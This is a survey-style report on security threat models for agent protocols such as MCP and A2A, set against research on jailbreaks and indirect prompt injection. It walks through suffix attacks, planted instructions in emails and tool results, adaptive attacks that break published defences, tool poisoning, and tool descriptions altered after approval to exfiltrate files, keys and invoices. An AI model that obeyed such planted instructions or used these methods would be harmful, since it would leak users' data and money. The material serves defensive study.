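# Threat models for agent interoperability protocols, compared with those for single-model prompt injection

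## Agent protocols and what a threat model specifies

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps and calls other software to look things up or get things done. An agent protocol is a shared set of message rules for those calls. The two best known are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand work to another. Without a shared protocol, connecting N applications to M tools takes N×M connectors, one for each pair. A shared protocol reduces this to N+M, as Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues point out in *A2ABREAK* (2026). Interest in such rules predates language models. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts its timeline in 1993 with KQML, a message language for knowledge-based programs.

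The tool or agent at the other end of the connection often belongs to someone else, who may be careless, hostile, or no longer in control of their own machines. The risk depends on what someone in that position could do, which a threat model spells out.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model starts with the assets worth protecting, such as money, private files, a login, or the correctness of an answer. It then describes the attacker's position, knowledge, powers, and goal. The position is the place in the system from which the attacker acts, such as the far end of a connection or a point in the middle of it. Knowledge is what the attacker has found out beforehand, such as which model the agent runs on. Powers are what the attacker can do from that position, such as read messages, alter them, send new ones, or behave well for a month before attacking. Finally, the threat model names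 the trusted parts, which the analysis assumes are honest and working correctly, and defines success clearly enough that two people watching the same attack would agree on whether it worked.

Calling a system secure means very little without specifying the attacker, and a success rate measured against one attacker is a poor guide to another. For example, locking a bank card after three wrong PIN guesses works well against a thief who finds the card in the street, but does nothing against someone who films the keypad and then steals the card. The asset, the attacker's goal and the defence are the same in both cases, and only the attacker's position and knowledge differ.

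Assumptions about which components are trusted are easy to leave unstated, but they limit which attacks an analysis can find. For example, an analysis that assumes every tool server is honest will miss attacks by tool servers.

### The Model Context Protocol

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) dates the idea for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the summer of 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the protocol as open source that November. *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a chapter of the current specification, defines three components. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or a coding tool. It runs the model, holds the user's permissions and asks for consent. For each outside connection, the host creates a client, a small connector that communicates with exactly one server. The server, or tool server,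 can offer tools (functions the agent can run), resources (data the agent can read) and prompts (reusable templates). It may run on the user's own laptop or on another company's machines.

A typical tool call runs as follows.

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns a list with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which sets out the arguments that the tool takes.
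2. The host puts this list into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. The user's request is in there too.
3. The model picks a tool and writes a call with arguments filled in. The host may check the call or show it to the user, and the client sends it.
4. The server does the work, in whatever way its operator has set up, and returns a result. The host adds the result to the context and the model carries on from there.

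Whoever writes the server supplies text to the model through both the tool descriptions and the tool results. The descriptions usually arrive first, before anyone has used the tool. The Model Context Protocol overview leaves context management to the application, so the host decides how to lay out this text and whether to mark some of it as less trustworthy.

The architecture includes the principle that a server should receive only the context it needs, and should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This limits what a server receives, but not what its text can do once it is in the context alongside the output of all the other servers. The host is also responsible for enforcement. An overview of the previous revision, from Model Context Protocol (2025), states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and that developers should build the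 consent screens and access controls. Two users with the same tool servers can therefore have quite different protection, depending on which host they run.

The current revision, dated July 28, 2026, removes the handshake that opened a session between client and server, along with the session ID that later requests carried (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This matters for anyone reading older security papers. Each request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and list of capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it. A server that has to remember something, like the half-finished checkout in an example from *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), issues a handle, such as a basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. A server that supports only the new revision has no protocol session ID for an attacker to steal. But the handle takes over part of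 the old ID's role, and it sits in the model's context, where other text can influence what the model does with it.

The revision also deprecated sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the host's model. According to Jaiswal, sampling was deprecated because it made servers depend on the client's model and complicated the trust boundaries between them. Deprecated features keep working for at least twelve months, so threat models still need to include sampling.

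### Agent2Agent

In A2A, which Google released in April 2025, a client agent sends work to a remote agent that another party usually runs. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) summarizes the protocol as four objects. The agent card is a file listing the agent's identity, skills, network address and login requirements, normally kept at a fixed address on the operator's website. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is the unit of work, with an ID, a history and a state such as "working", "input required" or "completed". An artifact is a task's output, such as a report.

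To delegate work, the client agent fetches the card, logs in by the method the card lists and sends a message. The remote agent either replies at once or opens a task. It can pause the task to ask for more information or a fresh login, and Lotfi and colleagues read the specification as allowing this loop to repeat without limit. The task ends, ideally with an artifact.

The client cannot see how the remote agent does its work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this opaque execution, meaning that agents cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Few companies would join a scheme that exposed how their product works, but this opacity also prevents the client from checking what the remote agent did with the data it received. The agent's card is weak evidence of what the agent can do, because the operator writes it, nobody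 has to verify the skills on it, and signing it is optional. A signature would show who published the card, not whether the agent can do what the card advertises. Yet a client agent may read those skills when it decides where to send work.

Lotfi and colleagues distinguish the two protocols by trust, treating an MCP server as a subordinate under the host's full control and an A2A agent as an autonomous peer. This seems to overstate the host's control over MCP servers. A host controls which calls it sends and what it does with the answers, but not how a server running on someone else's machines produces them. The distinction is also becoming less clear. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes tool servers that run long jobs of their own and supply the model with skills, which are written guidance for multi-step work. Anthropic writes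 that Claude can now treat a server "more like it works with another agent".

### ANP and Agora

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is one of two less established protocols meant for agents that have had no previous dealings. It is peer-to-peer and relies on decentralized identifiers, a web standard that lets an agent prove its identity with its own cryptographic key instead of the provider account most services use. Agents can then negotiate which message format to use.

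Agora goes further and fixes hardly any format in advance. According to *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiate protocol documents, which are written descriptions of how a given kind of exchange should go. Each document has a unique identifier, and other agents that find it can adopt it instead of negotiating a new one.

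### Who uses the protocols and who governs them

Adoption of MCP and A2A is hard to compare because MCP has usage figures, while A2A mostly has lists of supporters. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software development kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier, and 5 billion in total. Downloads overstate use because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are a better sign of use. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, but doesn't give the absolute number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, reports that more than 10,000 MCP connectors are available for Claude.

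Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) cites over 150 organizations supporting A2A and some production uses. In one of these, Huawei's phone assistant Celia passes tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. A2A's first stable version, 1.0, dates from March 2026.

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts both protocols. MCP moved there in December 2025 and A2A in August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

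### Access tokens and trust boundaries

An access token is a string that a login service issues to a program, usually after a user has agreed. The program attaches the token to its requests, and the receiving service accepts it in place of a password. A token normally has an expiry time and a scope, which is the list of things it permits, such as reading mail but not sending it. Many tokens can be used by anyone who holds them. MCP has its own rules for issuing and checking tokens, built on the common web standard OAuth. In A2A, each agent authenticates only to the next one in the chain. If one agent delegates to a second and the second delegates to a third, the protocol gives the third no information about who started the chain.

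A trust boundary is a point where a system receives data or requests from a party it does not control. It is good practice to check whatever crosses it. This is manageable for ordinary software because its input has an expected format, such as a number for an amount. It is harder for a language model because its input is free text, with no fixed format to separate information from instructions.

### An assistant that pays invoices

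A furniture maker gives its accounts clerk an AI assistant. The company runs the host, and an AI developer supplies the model. A software vendor operates the first tool server, which reads the mailbox where suppliers send their invoices. A payments firm operates the second, which can move money out of the company's bank account. The host delegates credit checks to a credit bureau's remote agent over A2A. A login service issues the tokens. The company found both servers and the agent in an online registry, and its outgoing traffic passes through an intermediary, a gateway.

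On an ordinary Friday, the clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoices due that week and to check any new supplier first. The model calls the email tool, and the invoices come back into its context. One is for a €4,000 deposit to a timber merchant the company has never used. The host sends the merchant's name and registration number to the credit bureau's agent, which returns a favourable report. The model writes a payment call, the clerk approves it, and the payments firm sends the money.

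| Link | What crosses it | Who controls the far end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clerk and host | Requests, approvals | The clerk |
| 2. Host and model | The whole context; the model's proposed calls | The AI developer |
| 3. Senders and mailbox | Emails, invoices | Anyone who knows the address |
| 4. Mailbox and email tool server | Stored mail, the mailbox token | The software vendor |
| 5. Host and email tool server (MCP) | Tool descriptions, search terms, email text, a token | The software vendor |
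| 6. Host and payment tool server (MCP) | Tool descriptions, payee, amount, account number, a token | The payments firm |
| 7. Payment tool server and bank | Payment orders | The bank |
| 8. Host and credit agent (A2A) | Agent card, supplier details, questions, the report, a token | The credit bureau |
| 9. Credit agent and its own tools or subcontractors | Unknown to the company | Whomever the bureau chooses |
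| 10. Host and login service | Sign-ins, new tokens | The login provider |
| 11. Company and registry | Names and addresses of servers and agents | The registry's operator |

The gateway carries links 5, 6 and 8. No link joins the two tool servers, so in this setup an email can affect a payment only through the model or through a clerk who believes the model's output.

The assets are the company's money, the contents of the mailbox, the tokens and the accuracy of the credit report. Each needs its own test for whether an attack has succeeded. An attack on the money succeeds if the €4,000 ends up in an account other than the timber merchant's. An attack on the mailbox may succeed long before any money moves, even if every payment is correct.

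### The missing official version

No single official threat model covers these protocols or a system that combines two of them. The MCP project publishes a guide for developers, server operators and security reviewers, *Security Best Practices* (2025), which lists risks and attack methods. Several outside groups have also compiled threat lists. In a 2026 survey of the research, Anbiaee and colleagues found no fully formal threat model for MCP and noted that Agora's design assumes the agents cooperate. A "standard" threat model for agent protocols can therefore only mean the set of assumptions that recur across the specifications and papers.

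Some papers state their assumptions in full. Lotfi and colleagues, for example, assume a compliant adversary, which may be a client, a remote agent or an intermediary that plays both roles in a delegation chain. This attacker knows the whole A2A specification, cannot break encryption, holds valid credentials and follows every rule, with even the optional safeguards switched on. An attack counts only if it breaches a security goal that the specification sets, by a route that none of its rules block. Because the assumptions are this strict, nobody can blame the findings on a developer who forgot a setting. They also exclude every attack that depends on such a developer, and there is no reason to think those are rare. In the invoice example, the compliant adversary could be the credit bureau's agent or another agent along link 9, but not the stranger who emails the accounts mailbox, since that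 person never sends an A2A message.

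## The attacker assumed in jailbreak and prompt injection research

Research on indirect prompt injection usually assumes a third-party attacker, like the stranger who emails the accounts mailbox, who plants instructions in content that a model reads while working for an honest user. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user (the clerk in the invoice example), who wants the model to break its developer's rules. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whether the attack defeats the model designer's intentions or the user's. They note that jailbreaks usually concern content that could harm the public, whereas injections harm specific users, for instance by leaking their files or sending emails in their name.

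| | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The user's side of the conversation | Content that a search or a tool brings in, such as an email |
| Assumed honest | The developer | The user, the developer and the tools |
| Knowledge | Anything from ordinary chat access to the model's full parameters | The same range, plus a guess about what the assistant will read |
| Budget | As many tries as the account allows, plus computing time | Often few deliveries to one victim, plus practice on a copy |
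| Goal | An answer that the developer forbids | An action that the user did not ask for |
| Success test | A person or a classifier judges the answer harmful | The harmful tool call happens, or the data or money moves |

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only send inputs and gets back either the probabilities of possible outputs or just the finished text. These levels describe knowledge of the model, but an injection attacker also benefits from knowing which tools the assistant has and what its user tends to ask for.

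Jailbreaks also target agents. AgentHarm, a test set used in *StepGuard* (2026), tests whether agents refuse openly malicious multi-step tasks, such as fraud. As in chatbot jailbreaks, the attacker is the person who sets the task.

### The suffix attack of 2023

Early jailbreaks took a lot of human ingenuity. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their attacker controls only the user's message, not the developer's system prompt or the markers that frame the conversation. Within that message, the search changes only a suffix after the forbidden request. The suffix is a string of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that usually looks like nonsense.

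The search looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply by agreeing, on the theory that a model that has started to comply will carry on. If x is the whole input, suffix included, and y is the agreeing opening, the attacker minimizes the loss

L(x) = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that opening. There are far too many suffixes to try them all. The method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens for each position, runs the model on a random batch of single-token replacements, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats. Summing the losses over several requests and several models produces one suffix that works on many of them.

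Searching for these suffixes requires white-box access, so Zou and colleagues ran the search on open models. The suffixes produced harmful answers to 99 of 100 test requests on Vicuna, a small open chatbot. The researchers then tried them on closed models, as a black-box attacker would. Success reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. The researchers suspect that the GPT models were so vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

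Optimizing even a short suffix took a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps of 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, for a 20-token suffix. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that optimization took about 12 hours on two high-end graphics chips, and that suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked much less well on other models. Zou and colleagues optimized against several models at once, which may partly explain why their suffixes transferred better. Gradient attacks on language models remain unreliable, and Nasr and colleagues recommend methods that work with ordinary text instead.

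### Instructions in someone else's content

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They write that researchers had previously assumed the attacker was the user typing the prompt. Their attacker cannot access the victim's conversation and writes only material that the application may retrieve. The attacker can leave instructions on a web page and wait for the application to retrieve them, or send them in an email that an assistant will process. The attacker can also hide instructions in an image, or in a short text that makes the model fetch a longer one.

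Greshake and colleagues showed that such attacks worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text invisible to a web page's reader could steer the model. The attacker needed little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model. In some cases, stating a goal seemed to be enough, without instructions for how to achieve it.

A prompt injection can arrive in the user's own message, as a jailbreak does. This happens when a user copies a passage from the attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot, unaware that it contains instructions. The user is then the victim, not the attacker, and a defence that treats everything in the user's message as trusted would miss the attack.

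### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Two benchmarks from 2024 gave researchers a way to measure this attacker. In *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker writes one field of one tool response. In one example, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attacker controls the body of the review, but not the reviewer's name or the rating. The user's request and the set of tools are fixed. The test assumes that the agent has already fetched the reviews correctly, and measures only what it does next.

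Combining 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions gives 1,054 cases. A direct harm attack succeeds when the agent's next action is the harmful tool call. A data theft attack succeeds when the agent fetches the private data and then sends it to the attacker. Attacks succeeded against GPT-4, prompted to act as an agent, in 24% of cases, and in 47% when the attacker's instructions began with a stock line telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. Even with that line, they succeeded in only 7.1% of cases against a version of GPT-4 trained for tool use.

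InjecAgent implicitly assumes an attacker who knows or can guess the details that a tool requires. About 30% of the instructions that GPT-4 drafted for the benchmark lacked a required detail, such as the currency for a Bitcoin sale, and Zhan and colleagues filled these in by hand.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is more realistic because it simulates office, Slack, travel and banking accounts that change as the agent acts, and the agent has to choose its own tool calls and finish the user's task. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. One banking task, paying a bill stored in a file, is close to the invoice example, and one attacker goal in that environment is to get as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account.

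In AgentDojo, the attacker fills in placeholders in the data, such as the body of an email or part of a file, but can't change the user's request, the tools or their documentation. An attack is a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns text for each placeholder. Debenedetti and colleagues use the correct sequence of tool calls for each task to put the placeholders where the agent will look, so AgentDojo doesn't measure how likely an agent is to never open the email containing the attacker's text.

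Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary code to check whether an attack had succeeded, for example by inspecting the accounts afterwards to see whether money had moved. They avoided using a language model as judge because a good injection might fool it too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a further check, which gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request to see whether it can do the task at all, since an incompetent agent can look secure. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% with an attack detector added. Knowing details such as the user's name helped the attacker only a little.

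An assistant that ignored every instruction in its mail would resist these attacks, but it would handle invoices badly because an invoice is a request from a third party. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* also uses, includes helpful third-party instructions, so a defence can score lower for ignoring too many instructions.

In both InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the tools are benign, but the data they return can contain an attacker's instructions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) treats tool descriptions and an agent's stored memory as separate paths by which outside content reaches the agent. Planting instructions in a tool's description is called tool poisoning, and neither benchmark lets the attacker edit tool descriptions.

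### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker uses a list of attack texts written before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker studies the defence, tries an attack and revises it based on the result. AgentDojo came with only fixed attacks, though Debenedetti and colleagues hoped that others would add adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues report that new defences were soon beating the fixed attacks.

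Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, with attackers who could adapt to them. Each attack repeats a loop of proposing texts, scoring them against the defended system, and using the best ones to write the next batch. They ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients, and the second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for progress. In the third, the search attack, a language model rewrote the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants saw the user's task and the attacker's goal, and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Nasr and colleagues allowed the attacks a lot of computing time because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, and left the question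 of how much computing time that requires for later work.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, the majority of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The gap was similar for models without added defences. On 80 AgentDojo cases, the standard fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, while the search attack succeeded in 75%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded in 30% and the search attack in 100%, and the median successful search took 13 queries.

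Human attackers did better than the search attack. On the 29 scenarios that both tried, the search attack succeeded on 69%, the best single contestant on 75%, and the contestants as a group on all of them. On many of the challenges fewer than one submission in ten worked, so a defense can block most attempts and still fail when many people attack it.

Knowing how a defence works can also help the attacker. MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs the agent a second time with the user's request swapped for a hidden dummy task, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defence's design. An attacker who knew the design reached 95% by writing instructions that applied only when the agent was doing its real task.

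The study shows that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks gives a buyer almost no information about how a defence would hold up against a determined attacker. However, its own success rates don't predict how often a stranger's email would work. When the search attack was tested against a detector, it received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. Someone emailing the furniture maker gets no such feedback, although they could practise on a copy if they knew the host, the model and the tools. Nasr and colleagues also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic for agents at the time.

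### Injection rates for current models

Newer models are much harder to inject. Some system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of new models, now give injection rates for several attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July results on an indirect injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
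|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The rate on a single attempt was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Newer models have followed, including Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 99% for a hundred attempts at 4.7%. The measured 63% is well below that,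 which suggests that almost no attacks work in some scenarios, while a few attempts are enough in others. If so, an attacker who can choose the scenario would do better than the average.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in any of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

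Reading a trend across cards is risky. Digital Applied (2026) cites an adaptive attack on coding agents that succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of zero in a coding test, but the higher rate for Opus 4.8 seems more likely to reflect a stronger attack than a weaker model.

Injection results are harder to compare across companies. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection, but these scores cannot be converted into an attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. VentureBeat compared the companies' documents in the spring and found that Anthropic tested four kinds of agent work, while OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks arriving through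 connectors. Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3.x, and Meta used AgentDojo. Benchmarks also differ in difficulty. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor claims to have the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds against Gemini 4 Carbon.

Labs have started to work with outside attackers. Staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK governments' AI institutes co-wrote a study that drew on a large public prompt injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

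An attack success rate of zero in testing can still rise when someone tries a new kind of attack. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes tests of Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which replaces requests for permission with an automatic safety check. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. The server for Rehberger's website refused the agent's normal request and led it to download an archive. The agent then ran one of Rehberger's files while trying to read the archive's contents, although the website never told it to do anything harmful.

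Rehberger controlled both how a server behaved and what the model read. An attacker who can only fill in a text placeholder could not have carried out this attack, so a benchmark that assumes such an attacker would not have revealed it.

### Training, filters and guards

Most defences against indirect injection rely on the model, or a separate component, to recognize planted instructions. To have the model do this, developers train it on examples of attacks so that it follows the user's instructions and ignores instructions in the data. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way, let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive ones. Attacks on trained models often worked by imitating a message from the system.

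Simpler defenses rely on the prompt alone. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. The search attack succeeded against each defense more than 95% of the time, while fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

All of these rely on the host to correctly separate trusted text from untrusted text. Training a model to distrust tool results does not teach it to distrust tool descriptions, which it must follow to use the tools.

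Input filters are separate classifiers that scan text for attacks before the main model acts on it. Nasr and colleagues tested four, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model. Three let through at least 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary office notes, such as a supposed company policy about logging calendar changes. A filter strict enough to stop those will also stop legitimate notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's tasks with the Protect AI filter in place and 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, which seems right given how many there are.

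A host could run the same filter over tool descriptions. But legitimate descriptions are full of instructions to the model, so filtering would be harder, and these benchmarks don't show how well it would work.

*StepGuard* puts the check later, between the model's proposed tool call and its execution. A guard there can catch a suspicious payment regardless of which text prompted it, but it needs criteria for what counts as suspicious.

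### CaMeL and separation by design

Some designs decide which tools to call before any untrusted data arrives, so they don't depend on recognizing an attack. CaMeL (2025) divides the job between two models. The planner receives the user's request and the available tools, and writes the task as a short program. The reader extracts values from untrusted text but cannot call tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks security rules before each tool call.

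For the furniture maker, it could go like this.

1. The clerk asks the assistant to pay the week's invoices and check new suppliers. The planner writes a program that fetches the invoices, gets the supplier, amount and account number from each, requests a credit report on anyone new, asks the clerk for approval and pays.
2. The interpreter fetches the emails and passes them to the reader, which returns the timber merchant's name, the €4,000 and an account number.
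3. A stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. The reader may well be taken in, but it has no tools, and the program has no forwarding step. The mailbox stays where it is.
4. Another stranger sends a fake invoice in the timber merchant's name with a different account number. This doesn't need to change the program, because taking the account number from the invoice is part of the plan. A rule could block account numbers that come from an email unless they match the company's records, but a new supplier has no record to match. The clerk would have to phone the merchant.

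The protection in step 3 doesn't depend on how clever the email is. The attack used by Nasr and colleagues was therefore guaranteed to fail against CaMeL and similar designs in most of the scenarios, so they left those designs out of their tests. CaMeL's absence from their list of broken defences doesn't mean that it survived the same adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues also point out that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. For example, if the clerk asks the assistant to do whatever the merchant's latest email requests, the planner can't write the steps in advance.

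CaMeL trusts the user's request, the planner, the interpreter and the security rules. It must also trust the tools, because the planner reads their descriptions before it writes the program, so a dishonest description could shape the plan, and because the interpreter cannot check whether the payment firm's server did what it reported. The email tool's vendor, unlike the strangers who write to the mailbox, controls both the tool's description and its server.

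## The malicious or compromised tool server

The operator of a tool server writes the descriptions that the model reads, receives the arguments of every call and produces the results. The operator can also change the descriptions and results later. As in single-model prompt injection, a malicious operator can plant instructions for the model. The operator can also return false data or keep a copy of what the host sends, without giving the model any instructions. If the server runs on the user's computer, its code can act there directly.

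### Instructions in the tool description

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs. The company built a tool that adds two numbers and gave it a third argument for a side note. The tool's description told the model to read certain files on the user's computer, copy their contents into the side note and not mention this to the user. One file held the settings for the user's other tool servers, which often include passwords. Another was a private key for logging in to remote machines. When the researchers had Cursor, a coding agent, use the tool, it read the files and sent them to the server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid part of the arguments, including the key.

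In this attack, the server's author supplies both the malicious instruction and the channel that carries out the stolen data. An attacker who controls only the text of an email has to rely on the tools the agent already has, which may not be able to send data anywhere the attacker can read it.

A poisoned tool can do harm even if the agent never calls it. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line*, from later that month, presents a tool whose description claimed that the user's operating system needed a special prefix on every command. The prefix actually made the user's home folder readable and writable by everyone on the machine. The applications Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed this instruction when they used other tools.

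MCP hosts are supposed to get the user's consent before calling a tool, but a poisoned description enters the context before the user has a call to approve. The user may still be able to approve the resulting command. Trail of Bits doubts that this helps much, because many coding tools let users turn approval off and people often consult an assistant about things they don't understand well. For example, a developer working in an unfamiliar language is unlikely to spot a harmful addition to a plausible command.

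Both demonstrations used models from early 2025. They show that the attack is possible, but give little idea of how often it would work against a current model.

A host could check descriptions before the model reads them. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP clients and found that five had no such check. Six of the seven ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and outcomes still differed between clients, so the host's design matters. Huang and colleagues also conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their test can't support that because it hardly varied the model.

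### Arguments, results and questions to the user

The input schema determines what data the server can request. If the payment server's schema includes a field for the full text of each invoice, supposedly to catch duplicates, the model will probably supply it. The request looks so ordinary that a filter for planted instructions has little to detect. A schema can also mark arguments for copying into the headers of a web request, where intermediate gateways can read them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises developers not to mark passwords or personal data this way, but a hostile developer can ignore the advice.

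Servers can also attach annotations to a tool, such as a label marking it as read-only. Some hosts skip the confirmation step for read-only tools, so the payment server's operator could gain by mislabelling a tool that moves money. In a March post about annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that a server can claim a tool is read-only and delete files anyway. By default, a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive, though clients vary in how strictly they apply this.

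Huang and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues on "semi-honest" servers, which work properly but let the operator infer private information from the pattern of ordinary calls. The email server's operator could work out from the search terms which suppliers the furniture maker is about to pay.

A thief who runs a tool server may gain more from the results it returns than from the arguments it receives. Suppose the email server returns the timber merchant's genuine invoice with only the account number changed. The text contains no instruction, so training the model to resist injection doesn't help. An agent protected by CaMeL could still pay the thief, as it could pay a stranger's fake invoice. Unlike the stranger, the server's operator can alter the real invoice and then hide the merchant's emails asking where the money is.

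The specification requires servers to sanitize their outputs, but this doesn't help when the server's operator is the attacker. It also recommends that hosts validate results before passing them to the model. A tool can declare an output schema for this purpose, but the schema only checks the format, so a thief's account number would pass if it were correctly formatted.

A server can also respond to a call by asking the user for more information, and the host can show this request as a form. Akamai, an internet security company, says the July 2026 revision ends unsolicited prompts from servers, but warns that its interactive features could support phishing inside an AI application that users trust. A clerk who has learned never to type a bank password into a strange website might well type it into a form in the company's own assistant. On hosts that still support sampling, the server can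 also send prompts to the model.

### Changes after approval

A malicious server can change a tool after the user has approved it. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, describes an Invariant Labs demonstration of this attack. A user connects an assistant to a legitimate server for their WhatsApp account and to a second server that offers a fact of the day. The second server later replaces its harmless description with one containing instructions to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number, with the user's earlier messages attached. The instructions also call for a long run of spaces before the stolen text, which pushes it out of view in Cursor's approval window. Willison notes that some clients showed users the original description but didn't notify them when it changed.

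Microsoft (2026) described a similar attack in June, in a setting close to the furniture maker's. A finance team's agent can use the company's supplier records and email, and a third-party server that checks suppliers' bank details.

1. The team's service owner approves the third-party server, without a separate security review.
2. A developer updates the server. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but the description now tells the model to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to the call, supposedly to help detect fraud.
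3. The agent picks up the new description. If the company's setup doesn't require fresh approval after a change, nobody reviews it.
4. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the invoices and sends the summary along with the bank details.
5. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the summary to the attacker.

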